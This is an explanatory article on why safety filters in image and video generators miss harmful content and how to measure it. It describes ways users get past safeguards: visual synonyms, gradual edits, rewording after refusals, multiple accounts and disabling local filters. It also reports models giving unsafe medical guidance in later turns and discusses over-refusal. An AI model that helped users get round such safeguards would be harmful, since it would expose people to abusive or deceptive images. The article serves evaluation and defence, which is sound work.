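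The borrowed 1.72% may also be wrong for real attackers. The true rate could be lower, because OpenAI designed its prompts to be difficult and many people who want a forbidden picture will be less skilful. But real users can also try again after a refusal, which would raise the rate. They also won't choose the same mix of subjects as the test. If they mostly want sexual images, the low failure rate in that category will affect the overall rate more than the higher one for wrongdoing.

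OpenAI could estimate the real number by checking a random sample of the images that users receive. It says that it monitors its generators after release, but its published results for Images 2.0 and 2.5 don't include such an estimate. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one image in a million breaks the rules, OpenAI would need to check about 3 million images and find no violations. It would need an automated grader to do this, and if the grader wrongly flagged one harmless image in 1,000, people would have to review about 3,000 false alarms.

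## Why do output filters miss harmful images?

In OpenAI's test of ChatGPT Images 2.0, the output filter on its own missed 87 of 685 forbidden images. Independent researchers have tested other filters on generated pictures, and some of those filters missed most of the harmful ones. A filter may score a harmful picture as suspicious, but not enough to block it, or it may never have learned to recognise that kind of picture. The picture may also contain nothing that reveals the harm, however good the filter is.

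### Good scores, bad threshold

Suppose a filter gives ten pictures scores from 0 to 1. The four harmful ones get 0.90, 0.45, 0.35 and 0.25. The six harmless ones get 0.30, 0.20, 0.10, 0.08, 0.05 and 0.02.

| Threshold | Harmful pictures caught | Harmless pictures flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 6 |
| 0.33 | 3 of 4 | 0 of 6 |
| 0.22 | 4 of 4 | 1 of 6 |

This filter ranks pictures well. Researchers measure ranking with the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a random harmful picture scores higher than a random harmless one. In the example, the harmful picture scores higher in 23 of the 24 such pairs, so the AUC is 0.96. But with a threshold of 0.50, the filter still misses three quarters of the harmful pictures.

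Giakoumoglou, Schinas and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models*, found a similar pattern in real filters. They made 1,500 images with five downloadable generators, had at least four people rate each one, and ran three moderation systems on them with a threshold of 0.5. OpenAI's free moderation model had an AUC of 0.95 for self-harm but a recall of only 14.9%. The published percentages fit these counts:

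| System | Self-harm images caught | Other images flagged as self-harm |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI moderation model | 14 of 94 | 1 |
| Amazon Rekognition | 61 of 94 | about 290 |
| Google ShieldGemma | 55 of 94 | about 530 |

OpenAI's model would do somewhat better in use than these results suggest, because images that raters called "mild" counted as harmful, and a product that blocked anything flagged for violence would also have stopped some of the self-harm images. Even so, a lower threshold would have caught more.

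Developers can let customers choose the threshold. Google's newer filter returns a score for this reason, according to the ShieldGemma Team's *ShieldGemma 2* (2025). Developers can also vary the threshold by risk, as OpenAI did in Sora by setting stricter thresholds for uploaded images than for text prompts. But a stricter threshold also blocks more harmless images. If ChatGPT's users make 4 billion images a week, wrongly flagging one more harmless image in every thousand would block about 4 million more a week.

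OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) describes a way to make false alarms less disruptive to users. When the output filter detected a sexual image, the system ran the prompt again and used the filter to steer the noise removal away from such images. On prompts chosen because they tended to produce racy images by accident, the rate of racy images fell to 0.7%. Someone whose picnic scene was wrongly flagged would get a different picnic instead of a refusal, so OpenAI could flag more doubtful images.

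### Pictures unlike the training data

Moving the threshold reduces one kind of mistake but increases another. Better training can reduce both, as with DALL·E 3's filter for sexual content. OpenAI tested the filter on 64 difficult images, many of which were harmless except for a small area, and the first version caught only one.

The training labels were part of the problem. OpenAI had labelled images as unsafe if their prompts were unsafe, but unsafe prompts often produce safe images, so it used a Microsoft image classifier to correct the labels. It also pasted sexual images over a fifth of the area of harmless ones to train the filter to detect small details, and made matching examples with harmless patches so that the filter wouldn't just learn to detect pasted rectangles. The filter had also processed only the centre of each picture, so OpenAI changed it to score three sections and use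 the highest score.

The final version caught 50 of the 64 images. On a different test, its false positive rate fell from 22.3% to 10.4%, while its recall barely changed. OpenAI used the 64 images to compare versions during development, so the improvement on new images may have been smaller.

A filter trained on photographs can also struggle with generated pictures. Qu, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *UnsafeBench*, tested eight classifiers on about 10,000 images, half from the web and half from generators. They used the F1 score, which combines precision (P) and recall (R):

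F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

For sexual content, Stable Diffusion's filter had an F1 score of 0.833 on the web images and 0.727 on the generated ones. The only classifier trained exclusively on generated images scored higher on them, at 0.815 compared with 0.692 on the web images. So generated images aren't necessarily harder to classify, but a filter needs some in its training data.

Qu and colleagues noticed that filters often missed nudity or violence in an artistic style, or in a grid of several small pictures. To test whether style and layout were the cause, they made painted and grid versions of real photographs that the filters had judged correctly. The filters generally did worse as the style became stronger or the grid finer. The test was small, with only 17 photographs and 153 variations left after a check that the content hadn't changed. They then trained their own filter on both kinds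 of image, and it did better on generated pictures.

Filters can also do much worse on one generator's images than another's. When Giakoumoglou and colleagues used sexual prompts, OpenAI's moderation model flagged 45.8% of the images from AbsoluteReality, a retrained version of Stable Diffusion, but only 10.4% of those from FLUX.1-dev. In the smaller sample that people rated, 54% of AbsoluteReality's images and 66% of FLUX's contained sexual content. FLUX's images may have been milder, but a developer who relied on the filter would have wrongly concluded that FLUX produced sexual content less often.

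To find its filter's weak spots before training it, Google wrote image prompts that an earlier version of ShieldGemma misjudged, then used the resulting images as training examples. This raised the F1 score (on a scale of 0 to 100) from 91.3 to 93.7 for dangerous content and from 82.3 to 85.0 for violence, but made no difference for sexual content. Google's main test used images from the same data-generation system that had supplied some of the training images. The F1 score for sexual content was 88.6 on that test, but 64.2 on UnsafeBench images that Google relabelled to fit its policy. The two tests had different mixes of images, which affects F1, but a gap that large suggests that the filter had learned to judge images like those in Google's test better than others.

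Filters can also miss harmful text inside an image. Older generators produced mostly gibberish, so filters could safely ignore it, but newer ones can write legibly. ShieldGemma 2 isn't designed to judge harm that comes from combining a picture with the text on it. OpenAI's moderation model checks images for sexual content, violence and self-harm, but checks only text for hate, harassment and instructions for crimes. This probably explains why it caught only 4.3% of the hateful images in the 2026 study. A developer could extract the words from a picture and run them through a text filter, but generated text may be misspelt or distorted, which makes it harder for software to read.

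### Harm that isn't in the picture

A cartoon poster can give dangerous medical advice without showing anything violent or sexual, and a fake bank record can look like a real one. In *FVH-Bench*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) call this "functional visual harm", meaning harm that comes from what an image helps someone do. They tested detectors on 500 generated images that people had confirmed as harmful and 200 harmless ones of the same types.

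| Detector | What it received | Harmful images caught | Harmless images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| LlavaGuard v1.2 | Image | 1.6% | 0% |
| ShieldGemma 2 | Image | 5.6% | 5.5% |
| Llama Guard 4 | Image | 14.6% | 0% |
| ImageGuard | Image | 20.4% | 1.0% |
| Llama Guard 4 | Image and prompt | 43.0% | 0% |
| Shieldstral | Image | 44.0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4, one general question | Image | 62.6% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4, separate questions | Image | 90.8% | 0% |

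*LlavaGuard* (Helff, Friedrich and colleagues, 2024) introduces a filter built to follow different written policies. In Google's test of violent images, a version of it caught every violation, but about 60% of its flags were mistakes. Even a filter that is extremely sensitive to blood can fail to flag a forged document.

Llama Guard 4 caught almost three times as many of the same images when it also had the prompt, which could reveal what a picture was for. Google similarly judges Veo's captions and videos together. In its example, a caption about a pig and the accompanying video would each pass a separate check. But checking text and images together helps only when the filter receives the relevant text. A user can keep the real purpose out of the prompt, or download a harmless picture and add a false caption later.

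An output filter can't always tell from an image who is depicted. During an early trial of DALL·E 3, OpenAI found that the model occasionally drew public figures whom the prompt hadn't named. Checking prompts for names couldn't catch these, so OpenAI added an output filter for public figures. The same approach won't work for most private people, because the company would need a database of their faces, which would itself be a serious privacy problem.

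Consent isn't visible in a video, so OpenAI relied on Sora 2's opt-in cameo feature instead of a filter. It also acknowledged that some deceptive content was "not easily detectable by classifiers" and used watermarks and metadata, which may help viewers after the video has left the product.

People can also disagree about what a picture means. Annotators in the study by Giakoumoglou and colleagues disagreed about an image of a rally with British flags, since the flag isn't hateful but the rest of the scene might have been. Overall, they agreed much more often about sexual content and gore than about hate or stereotypes. More training won't help a filter much if the people who label its examples disagree.

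### Suggesting what the rules forbid

When OpenAI tested DALL·E 2 in 2022, it found that people could use visual synonyms to suggest forbidden things. The newsletter year2049 gave the example of ketchup in *DALL·E 2 🎨*, because ketchup can look like blood in a picture but the word isn't violent. Early versions of DALL·E 3 had the same weakness. OpenAI concluded that filtering the prompt wasn't enough.

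An output filter has a better chance than a prompt filter because it can analyze the red stain in the image. But it must still distinguish blood from food, and the user's prompt suggests food. Sexual innuendo and metaphor create the same problem, and OpenAI's testers used both to get past parts of the first Sora's safety stack in 2024. *Hate in Plain Sight* (2025) found that moderation classifiers did much worse when a hateful message was hidden in a larger scene than when it appeared alone.

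The older classifiers scored a picture based on patterns in their training examples. A safety reasoning model can instead assess what a picture shows, what it implies and which rule might apply. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0* card from April 2026 describes a model trained to reason about content policies. By September, OpenAI described the model as also reasoning about the intent behind the prompt. That could help with visual synonyms, such as a request for a man lying in the street covered in ketchup, where the ketchup stands in for blood. OpenAI's card for Images 2.5 doesn't give a separate score for visual synonyms, so it's hard to know how much this has helped.

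Zhu and colleagues provide indirect evidence. GPT-5.4 did much better when they replaced one general question with separate questions about whether the image had relevant content, whether the harm was substantial, whether the visual presentation supported the harm, and whether the context made it harmless. The same change raised the recall of Qwen3-VL, a small model with 8 billion parameters, from 49.8% to 80.4%, which was better than GPT-5.4 did with the general question.

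I expect a smaller improvement in a real product. The researchers built their questions around the same five types of harm they had used to create the prompts, so their method suited the test. The method also flagged none of the 200 harmless images, but a filter with a false positive rate of 1.5% would have about a 5% chance of doing that. For a product that makes billions of images, that rate would produce far too many false alarms.

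Reasoning can also be expensive. Qu and colleagues spent about $20 and 50 minutes checking 1,000 images with GPT-4V, an older OpenAI model. At that price, checking 4 billion images a week would cost $80 million weekly. Such checks have presumably become much cheaper, but cost still gives developers a reason to use a smaller model, ask fewer questions or check only some of the material.

### What a filter misses in a video

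Output filters for video can miss a brief image if they check only some of the frames. The first Sora's child-safety output classifiers checked two frames a second, or about 40 frames in its longest clips, which ran 20 seconds. Its scan for deceptive election content checked one frame a second. If an image appears at a random moment and stays on screen for a quarter of a second, a filter has a 50% chance of catching it at two frames a second and a 25% chance at one.

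Checking every frame of a video could catch harmful images that sampling misses, but it costs more and produces more false alarms. Suppose a filter wrongly flags one harmless frame in 1,000, and one flag is enough to block a clip. A 20-second clip at 24 frames a second has 480 frames. If the filter's mistakes were unrelated, checking 40 frames would block about 4% of harmless clips, and checking all 480 would block about 38%. The real increase would probably be smaller, because neighbouring frames look alike and mistakes would tend to cluster. The developer might still have to raise the threshold for flagging a frame, which would let more harmful frames through.

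Even a filter that checks every frame can miss harm that comes from the sound or the order of events. A clip of someone stealing a wallet from a stranger's bag could contain the same frames, in reverse order, as a clip of someone putting it there.

OpenAI's checks on Sora 2 include audio transcripts and scene descriptions. A description can record an action that no single frame shows, but it can leave out the important detail. Because a video takes several seconds to generate, OpenAI could run slower checks with a language model on the first Sora without making users wait longer.

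### Edits that start with a real photograph

When someone turns a colleague's work portrait into a swimwear picture, the harm is in the change. A filter that receives only the finished picture can't detect that change, even if it classifies the picture perfectly.

Better editing makes this problem worse. OpenAI advertises that Images 2.5 keeps more of a photograph's details when it changes the setting, style or composition. This helps someone retouching a family photo, but it also makes an abusive edit look more like the victim.

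OpenAI's combined check of the upload and the instruction may catch such an edit before generation. OpenAI says its final check analyzes the generated image, but doesn't specify whether the filter compares it with the original. A comparison would help when the instruction is vague and the model itself makes the picture sexual. It wouldn't show whether the person pictured had agreed, and it would be harder to apply if the user made several small edits, each acceptable on its own.

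### When users run the model themselves

A filter can block an image only if it runs. Companies such as OpenAI run their filters on their own servers, where users can't remove them. Stable Diffusion and some other generators have downloadable weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone who runs such a model on their own computer can turn the filter off. The filter can still protect people from images they didn't want to see, and companies that host the model can require it. But it does little to stop someone who runs the model themselves and wants forbidden images.

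Stable Diffusion's original filter was limited even when people used it. It compared a numerical summary of each image with those of preset concepts and blocked the image if it was close enough to any of them. *From Seed to Harvest* (2025) reports 17 concepts, while Qu and colleagues report 20. The examples they list are all sexual, and early audits criticised filters of this period for neglecting violence and gore. CompVis' model card for the filter has "More information needed" under training data, metrics and results.

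In *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026), the filter agreed with human labels on 59.0% of 400 generated images, compared with 89.2% for OpenAI's moderation model. Agreement can be misleading, though, because it also counts the harmless images. In the study by Giakoumoglou and colleagues, a filter that never flagged anything would have agreed with the human raters about self-harm on roughly 94% of the 1,500 images.

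Those researchers generated their images with downloadable models after switching off all external filters. People judged 89.2% of the images from gore prompts to be violent and 47.6% of those from sexual prompts to be sexual.

To protect a downloadable model, developers have to change the model itself. They can filter the training data so that the model learns less about forbidden subjects. This protection stays in the weights after download, but it covers only the subjects the developer filtered. In the 2026 study, Stable Diffusion 3.5 produced sexual images for 36% of the sexual prompts, a lower rate than three of the other four models, but it had the highest rate for gore, at 98%. Each figure comes from only 50 images, and the study didn't test what caused the difference, but a low rate in one category doesn't guarantee a low rate in another.

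Broad data filters can also remove too much. OpenAI found that its filters for sexual images had removed a disproportionate number of pictures of women, which made the model less likely to draw women. For DALL·E 3, it relaxed the broad filters and added narrower ones for graphic sexual content and hateful images.

Concept removal changes a model after its initial training. For example, a developer might retrain it so that a prompt for a naked person produces the same result as a prompt for a clothed one. Giakoumoglou and colleagues cite a method by Bai and colleagues (2026) that aims to suppress nudity, violence and hate while leaving other subjects intact. But a model can connect a subject with many words and images, so removing the obvious connections may leave others, and removing too many can damage its other abilities.

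Neither method stops people from retraining the model on the missing material. Juggernaut-XL is a retrained version of Stable Diffusion XL that its distributors advertise as able to make explicit images. It produced sexual images for 50% of the sexual prompts, compared with 32% for the original. Those samples were small, but the gap was larger when OpenAI's moderation model rated the full set of images, at 32.6% against 10.6%. Developers also can't recall a model once people have copies. Researchers found child abuse images in LAION-5B, a dataset used to train Stable Diffusion, and its maintainers later released a cleaned version. Stable Diffusion 1.5 was trained on the earlier data, and people can still use it.

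Websites where people post generated images can run their own output filters, but they usually have neither the prompt nor the original photograph, so they must judge the picture with less information than the company that runs the generator has.

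## What changes when a user keeps trying?

OpenAI's unsafe output rate of 1.09% for ChatGPT Images 2.5 describes one attempt at each prompt in a fixed adversarial test. A real user who gets a refusal or a harmless picture can try again. Suppose every attempt has the same probability *p* of getting a forbidden image past the filters, and no attempt affects the next. The probability of at least one success in *n* attempts is then

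P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Here (1 − p)ⁿ is the chance that all n attempts fail. With p = 1.09%, a user would have about a 10% chance of succeeding within 10 attempts, 50% within 64 and 67% within 100.

### Why the formula isn't a forecast

The 1.09% is an average over many prompts, and different mixtures of prompts can have the same average. The table shows what would happen if a user repeated a prompt chosen at random from each of three invented mixtures.

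| How often the prompts succeed | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every prompt succeeds 1.09% of the time | 1.09% | 10% | 67% |
| A tenth of prompts succeed 10.9% of the time, the rest never | 1.09% | 7% | 10% |
| 1.09% of prompts always succeed, the rest never | 1.09% | 1.09% | 1.09% |

All three systems would get the same score on OpenAI's test. In the last one, repeating a prompt achieves nothing.

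Real generators fall somewhere between the first and last rows. In *Robust and Generalizable Safety Steering for Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformers*, Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026) made ten images from each prompt with two downloadable generators that had no commercial filters. Two classifiers then flagged the unsafe images.

| Generator | Unsafe images | Prompts with at least one unsafe image in ten | What the formula predicts |
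|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1 Dev | 24.7% | 54.0% | 94% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 45.7% | 77.8% | 99.8% |

Ten attempts roughly doubled the success rate for FLUX, a much smaller increase than the formula predicts. Some prompts repeatedly produced unsafe images, while others produced none in ten tries. A commercial product would have lower rates, and its filters could make repeated attempts at the same prompt more or less likely to give the same result.

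Xue and colleagues also tried several ways of making the generators safer. With one of them, SAeUron, the share of unsafe images from FLUX fell from 24.7% to 21.0%, but the share of prompts that produced at least one in ten attempts rose from 54.0% to 57.3%. The same thing happened with Stable Diffusion. A test with one image per prompt would have counted SAeUron as an improvement, even though it slightly helped a user who was willing to try ten times. (SAeUron competes with the researchers' own method, which reduced both rates, so they may have put less effort into tuning it.)

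Developers can use the differences between prompts to estimate what would happen over many attempts. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, assume that the prompts' success probabilities follow a Beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1. If S(n) is the share of prompts that succeed within n attempts, the share for a larger number N is approximately

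S(N) = 1 − (1 − S(n)) × (n/N)^α

The exponent α comes from fitting the curve to the test results, and it is small when many prompts almost never succeed. If 30% of prompts succeeded within 100 attempts and α were 0.4, about 72% would succeed within 1,000. On text models, the method used 100 attempts per prompt to predict success within 1,000, with an average error below 2 percentage points, compared with about 12 for a simpler method.

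Feng and colleagues also found that one attack method did worse than another against a text model on the first attempt but had overtaken it by the fifteenth. Their calculation treats attempts as independent, though, so it doesn't cover a user who learns from each result.

### What a user gains from another attempt

The simplest gain from retrying is a new random draw. *SPOT* (2026) notes that the same prompt can produce different images because the starting noise differs. One of those images may be more explicit than the others or score just below the filter's threshold.

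The clearest test of pure repetition used a text model. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent 50 harmful requests, unchanged, 100 times each to Llama 2-7B-Chat, an old downloadable chatbot. According to one automated grader, half of the requests succeeded at least once, compared with none when the researchers tested the unaltered requests without the 100 repetitions.

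A very small failure rate can produce this pattern. If each request had a 0.7% chance of success per attempt, about half would succeed within 100 attempts. But if each of the 50 requests were tried only once, there would be about a 70% chance that none would succeed.

Repetition also gives the grader more chances to make a mistake. If it wrongly marked one harmless response in 200 as harmful, about 39% of requests that never succeeded would appear to succeed within 100 attempts. When Nguyen and colleagues used a cruder grader that only checked for refusal phrases, it counted all 50 requests as successes, although some of the responses were incoherent or unrelated.

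A user who keeps trying also gains information. According to OpenAI, Sora's testers noticed over many attempts which kinds of requests triggered the safeguards, and they changed their wording to avoid refusals. When a user learns this way, *p* rises from one attempt to the next, and the formula underestimates the chance of success. But *p* could also fall if the user tries the most promising ideas first and then runs out.

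An outside test of Sora 2 gives some idea of how often rewording works. In *OpenAI's Sora*, an analysis for the misinformation tracker NewsGuard, Rubinson and Chomnalez (2025) asked for videos of 20 false news claims and reworded each refused request up to twice. They got videos for 11 claims on the first attempt and for five of the other nine after rewording, or 16 in total. The formula would have predicted about 18, but with only 20 claims the difference could be due to chance.

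Information about which requests work can also go out of date. Rubinson and Chomnalez found that a request that produced a video resembling a public figure on 10 October failed on several accounts five and six days later. OpenAI may have fixed the weakness, or the first result may have been due to chance.

The remaining gains come from building on earlier results. A user can move towards forbidden content gradually, so that no single step looks like a big change, or use a borderline result as the starting point for the next request. Sora's testers did both. They eventually developed their most worrying video into forbidden content that they could not get with a single prompt. For content like that, *p* may be practically zero on a first attempt, in which case the formula would wrongly predict that persistence is useless. OpenAI didn't publish how many attempts this took or how often it worked.

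### Several steps compared with one

In *UniSAFE*, Lee, Cho and colleagues (2026) measured how gradual editing affects image models. They wrote 781 descriptions of forbidden images and turned them into different kinds of test. In one, the model received a single text request. In another, it made a picture and then edited it three times, each time building on the previous image. Three AI models judged the results, and their average ratings closely matched those of human raters on a sample.

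| Model | Harmful result from one request | Harmful result from four steps |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 26.4% | 31.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 44.0% | 53.9% |
| Qwen-Image | 73.1% | 53.9% |
| BAGEL | 66.8% | 60.2% |
| OmniGen2 | 55.8% | 17.4% |

These rates aren't comparable with OpenAI's 1.09%, but comparing them within each row is useful. The two commercial systems failed more often when the request was spread over four steps, while all eight downloadable models given both tests failed less often.

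The likely explanation is that the commercial systems had filters, and each step contained less that would trigger them. The downloadable models usually attempted the forbidden picture when asked for it directly, so splitting the request into steps gained little, and a weak editing model could spoil the picture at any of the four steps.

The type of request mattered as well as the number of steps. GPT-5 failed most often, at 34.8%, when a single request told it to combine several pictures that were harmless separately. Lee and colleagues prepared all four steps in advance. A determined user could adapt to a refusal or an unexpectedly useful image, and so might gain more than the 5 to 10 percentage points found in this test.

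More evidence about long conversations comes from models that reply in text. *TAF-MED* (2026) tested 4,000 three-turn conversations in which a user wanted medical guidance and said they intended to treat themselves. The models gave unsafe guidance in 26.4% of first replies, 63.0% of second replies and 53.1% of third replies. At least one reply was unsafe in 71.6% of the conversations. Some models became safe again on the third turn, after the user had already received unsafe guidance.

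A model's first reply was also a poor guide to whether it would stay safe as the user kept trying. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave unsafe first replies less often than GPT-5.4 Mini (25.8% compared with 33.8%). But when the first reply was safe, Gemini gave an unsafe one later in 96.2% of conversations, compared with 70.9% for GPT-5.4 Mini. Someone who chose between them by first replies alone could pick the one more likely to give an unsafe reply later.

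Researchers have found a similar pattern in models that take pictures as input and answer in text. In *SafeMT* (2025), longer dialogues generally led to more harmful responses. In *LLaVAShield* (2025), the average harm score also rose with the number of turns. However, an additional turn didn't always raise it, and the study included few of the longest dialogues. It's unclear how far these results apply to image generators, which can have an output filter that inspects each picture.

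### Defences inside the conversation

A filter that sees only the latest request can't tell that the user has been moving towards something forbidden. A developer can give it the earlier requests and pictures too, but it may still fail to use them. In the examples in *MTMCS-Bench* (2026), models often handled the harmless early questions well and then carried on in the same way after the conversation turned harmful. *SafeMT* reports that reminding models of the safety rules during a dialogue helped, and *LLaVAShield* presents a safeguard for judging whole dialogues that contain images.

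Judging the whole conversation takes more computing power, because the filter must process more text at every turn. It can also cause over-refusal. A teacher who asks for a battle scene and then for a portrait of a schoolchild has probably moved on to another lesson, but a strict filter might treat the two requests as connected.

A user can also save a picture and upload it to a new conversation, without the conversation that produced it. A developer could in principle recognise its own pictures and check them more strictly. OpenAI puts an invisible watermark in its images, and it told NewsGuard that it could trace videos back to Sora with internal search tools. But it doesn't describe using either to link a picture to an earlier conversation. It also doesn't specify how much of the preceding conversation its input checks for Images 2.5 include.

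Developers can make refusals less informative. Sora's message, "This content may violate our content policies", didn't identify the rule or the part of the request that caused the problem. A vague message slows down someone who is looking for gaps, but they can still learn from whether each version of a request worked. It also hinders honest users, since an artist with a harmless idea won't know what to change.

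A model that draws a safe alternative reveals less about its rules than one that refuses. A user who asks for something violent and gets a milder scene may not know whether a rule changed the result or the model misunderstood the request. An artist with no harmful intent also still gets a picture.

OpenAI trained the thinking mode of Images 2.0 to draw safe alternatives, but after filtering it was hardly safer than instant mode. By the formula, the chance that at least one of 100 independent attempts succeeds is about 57% in thinking mode and 58% in instant mode. The training may still hinder users who learn from refusals, but OpenAI didn't test that. A safe alternative also gives users an image they can try to edit into something worse.

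### Limits on accounts

A rate limit restricts how many requests an account can make in a given period. If a service allowed 20 images a day, 100 attempts would take five days. Video generators are slower even without a rate limit. Sora 2 typically took up to five minutes to make a clip, so 100 clips made one after another could take more than eight hours. Neither delay changes the chance of success on each attempt. A strict limit also hinders designers, who may need dozens of drafts for legitimate work.

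A developer can also find patterns in an account's history that aren't visible in a single conversation. For Sora 2, OpenAI used automated systems and human review to detect patterns of misuse, and it could remove content or penalise users. It notified those users and let them respond. For Images 2.5, OpenAI doesn't specify how many violations lead to a suspension.

The published results for Images 2.5 allow an estimate of what suspending accounts might achieve. In OpenAI's test of the Sunburst variant, the safeguards blocked 21.9% of the prompts and 1.09% ended with a violating image, or about 20 blocks for each violating image. Suppose OpenAI suspended an account after its fifth block, and every attempt had these odds. A user who kept trying would have about a 22% chance of getting a violating image before being suspended, whereas someone with unlimited attempts would almost certainly get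 one eventually.

A user can undo much of this protection by opening new accounts. With three accounts and the same rule, their chance of success would rise to about 52%. A developer can make accounts harder to open by requiring a phone number, a payment card or proof of identity, but these requirements also affect people who have good reasons to stay anonymous.

Suspending every user after five blocked requests would be unfair. If the filters wrongly blocked 1% of a designer's harmless requests, the designer would reach the limit after about 500 requests. Reviewers therefore have to consider what the user asked for and whether the requests form a pattern, which takes longer than counting blocks.

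Account measures are weaker still against someone who moves to another service. The new company won't know about the earlier refusals unless the first one shares them, and each company may see only part of a series of edits. The same generator can also be available through several products, each with its own accounts. Someone who runs a downloadable model on their own computer doesn't need an account.

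### How to measure persistence

The most direct measure is success within *k* attempts, which is the share of prompts for which at least one of the first *k* attempts shows the user a violating image. Testers should choose *k* before the test starts, since otherwise they could easily stop at a flattering number. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends reporting results for several values of *k*, along with the success rate per attempt, confidence intervals and what the testers did after an early success. Testers should also explain how the attempts differed, because exact repeats, independent variations and attempts that respond to earlier results will give different curves of success against *k*.

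Another useful measure is the average number of attempts before the first failure. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports this for text models, based on 454 model-prompt combinations in which the model complied at least once. The average leaves out prompts that never caused a failure, so it needs to appear next to the share of prompts that never did.

In the same research, testing each prompt once misclassified 7.6% of prompts, and the researchers recommended at least three attempts. Three attempts will catch prompts that succeed often but will usually miss those that succeed rarely. If a prompt succeeds on 1.09% of attempts, three attempts would reveal the problem only about 3% of the time.

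To show who can get past the safeguards, a developer could give beginners and experienced red-teamers the same goals and number of attempts, then publish their success rates separately. If only the experts succeeded, the remaining weaknesses would matter less for casual misuse, at least until someone shared the method. The testers should use accounts with normal monitoring, so the developer can also report how many attempts each person made before the system flagged or suspended them.

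OpenAI's cards for the first Sora, Sora 2, Images 2.0 and Images 2.5 include none of these measures. The automated test for GPT-4o's image generator came closer because it used whole conversations, but OpenAI (2025) didn't break down the results by number of turns or attempts.

OpenAI may already have some of the missing data. It ran the Images 2.0 prompts through thinking mode more than once but published only the pooled result, so readers can't tell whether the 58 images that got past the filters came from 58 different prompts or from a few prompts that got through repeatedly.

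A basic test of ten attempts at each of the 3,112 prompts would need only 31,120 images, about as many as ChatGPT users make in five seconds. Testing people of different skill levels would take much longer, because they would need time to learn from their failures.

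## Where do refusal rules block too little or too much?

Some harmful pictures reach users at the first attempt because the developer's rules allow them. The chatbot Grok had a different problem: its safeguards failed to apply an existing rule. Bloomberg Law's *Grok Makes Sexual Images of Kids as Users Test AI Guardrails* (2026) reported that, around New Year 2026, Grok drew minors in minimal clothing even though its maker prohibited sexualising children.

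In October 2025, users made Sora 2 videos of dead celebrities. OpenAI blocked public figures by default but allowed historical ones, citing "strong free speech interests", according to MacRumors. Robin Williams's daughter Zelda called videos of her father "disgusting", and OpenAI paused videos of Martin Luther King Jr., SiliconANGLE (2025) reported. A more accurate filter would still have let most of these videos through, because the rules permitted them. OpenAI had to change the rule, and it let estates opt out.

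Rules and filters can also block too much:

| Source of the problem | Blocks too little | Blocks too much |
|---|---|---|
| Filter misapplies a rule | Grok sexualises a minor, which its policy forbids | A ban on explicit content stops a nightgown advertisement |
| Rule itself | Sora 2 allows videos that distress a dead man's children | DALL·E's old ban on public figures stops political satire |

Developers' test scores measure how well a system follows the developer's own rules, not whether those rules block too little or too much. OpenAI's grader counts a picture as violating if it breaks OpenAI's rules, so the company could lower its unsafe output rate just by permitting more. Similarly, if the rules forbade satire, a test of over-refusal would count blocking it as correct.

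### Four companies' written rules

SpaceXSI, the company behind Grok, was previously called xAI. Its current policy (2026) took effect on 14 August. Black Forest Labs' *Usage Policy* (2026), revised on 4 August, covers the FLUX generators, some of which anyone can download. The next table compares these policies with those of OpenAI and Google.

| Subject | OpenAI, 20 November 2026 | Google, 17 December 2024 | SpaceXSI, 14 August 2026 | Black Forest Labs, 4 August 2026 |
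|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public figures and satire | Bans using a likeness without consent in ways that could confuse authenticity | Bans undisclosed impersonation meant to deceive | Bans deceptive impersonation, defamation and "false light" | Bans realistic degrading or misleading depictions without consent |
| Sexual images of real adults | Bans non-consensual intimate content | Bans NCII and sexually explicit content | Bans undressing people and pornographic likenesses | Requires "verified, documented, and informed consent" |
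| Nudity of invented adults | No clause; the March 2025 image rules aimed to block erotic images | Bans content made for pornography or sexual gratification | No clause | No clause |
| Hate symbols | No clause; the March 2025 image rules allowed them in critical, educational or neutral contexts | No specific clause, but bans hate speech | No clause | No clause |

None of the four policies mentions satire by name. Suppose someone makes a realistic picture of a prime minister asleep during a debate and labels it as a joke. Google's rule would probably allow it because of the label. OpenAI's rule depends on whether people could still mistake it for a photograph, which they might if someone cropped out the label. SpaceXSI would have to decide whether it shows her in a false light. Black Forest Labs would have to decide whether it is degrading, and if so, the user would need her consent. An obvious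 cartoon would be much less likely to break any of the four policies.

The companies differ most on nudity. Elon Musk has said that Grok is supposed to allow upper-body nudity of imaginary adults, as in R-rated films, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*. Google's and OpenAI's image rules are stricter.

SpaceXSI has made its rules on real people more specific. In January 2025, xAI banned pornographic likenesses and violations of privacy. It was unclear whether this covered a picture of a real woman in a tiny bikini, which is revealing but arguably not pornographic. The August 2026 policy bans "undressing or nudifying real persons" and altering their image to put them in an intimate or sexual context.

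Filters can be stricter than the published policies on what users may do, as with Google Cloud's filter for photorealistic celebrities, so a user can follow the policy and still get a refusal.

### The argument for permissive rules

When OpenAI loosened its image rules in March 2025, Joanne Jang explained the reasoning in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*. She described a move from blanket refusals on sensitive subjects towards preventing real-world harm. She argued that AI company employees shouldn't decide what everyone else may create, and that they can't foresee most of the good uses.

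Jang's main argument is that a company can point to the harm it prevented by blocking a harmful picture, but nobody can point to the jokes, lessons and inventions that a broad ban prevented. She objected to asking whether people "really need" better memes when someone could use a meme to hurt others. In her view, that question weighs small everyday benefits against a hypothetical worst case, which nearly always outweighs them.

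Jang argued that refusals can be insulting. An earlier system had refused to make a person in a picture look heavier or more Asian, which implied that being either was offensive. She wanted staff to ask whether a request was likely to cause harm or only made them uncomfortable.

She favoured an opt-out list for public figures because OpenAI would otherwise have to decide who was important enough to protect. The list also allows satire of anyone who hasn't opted out.

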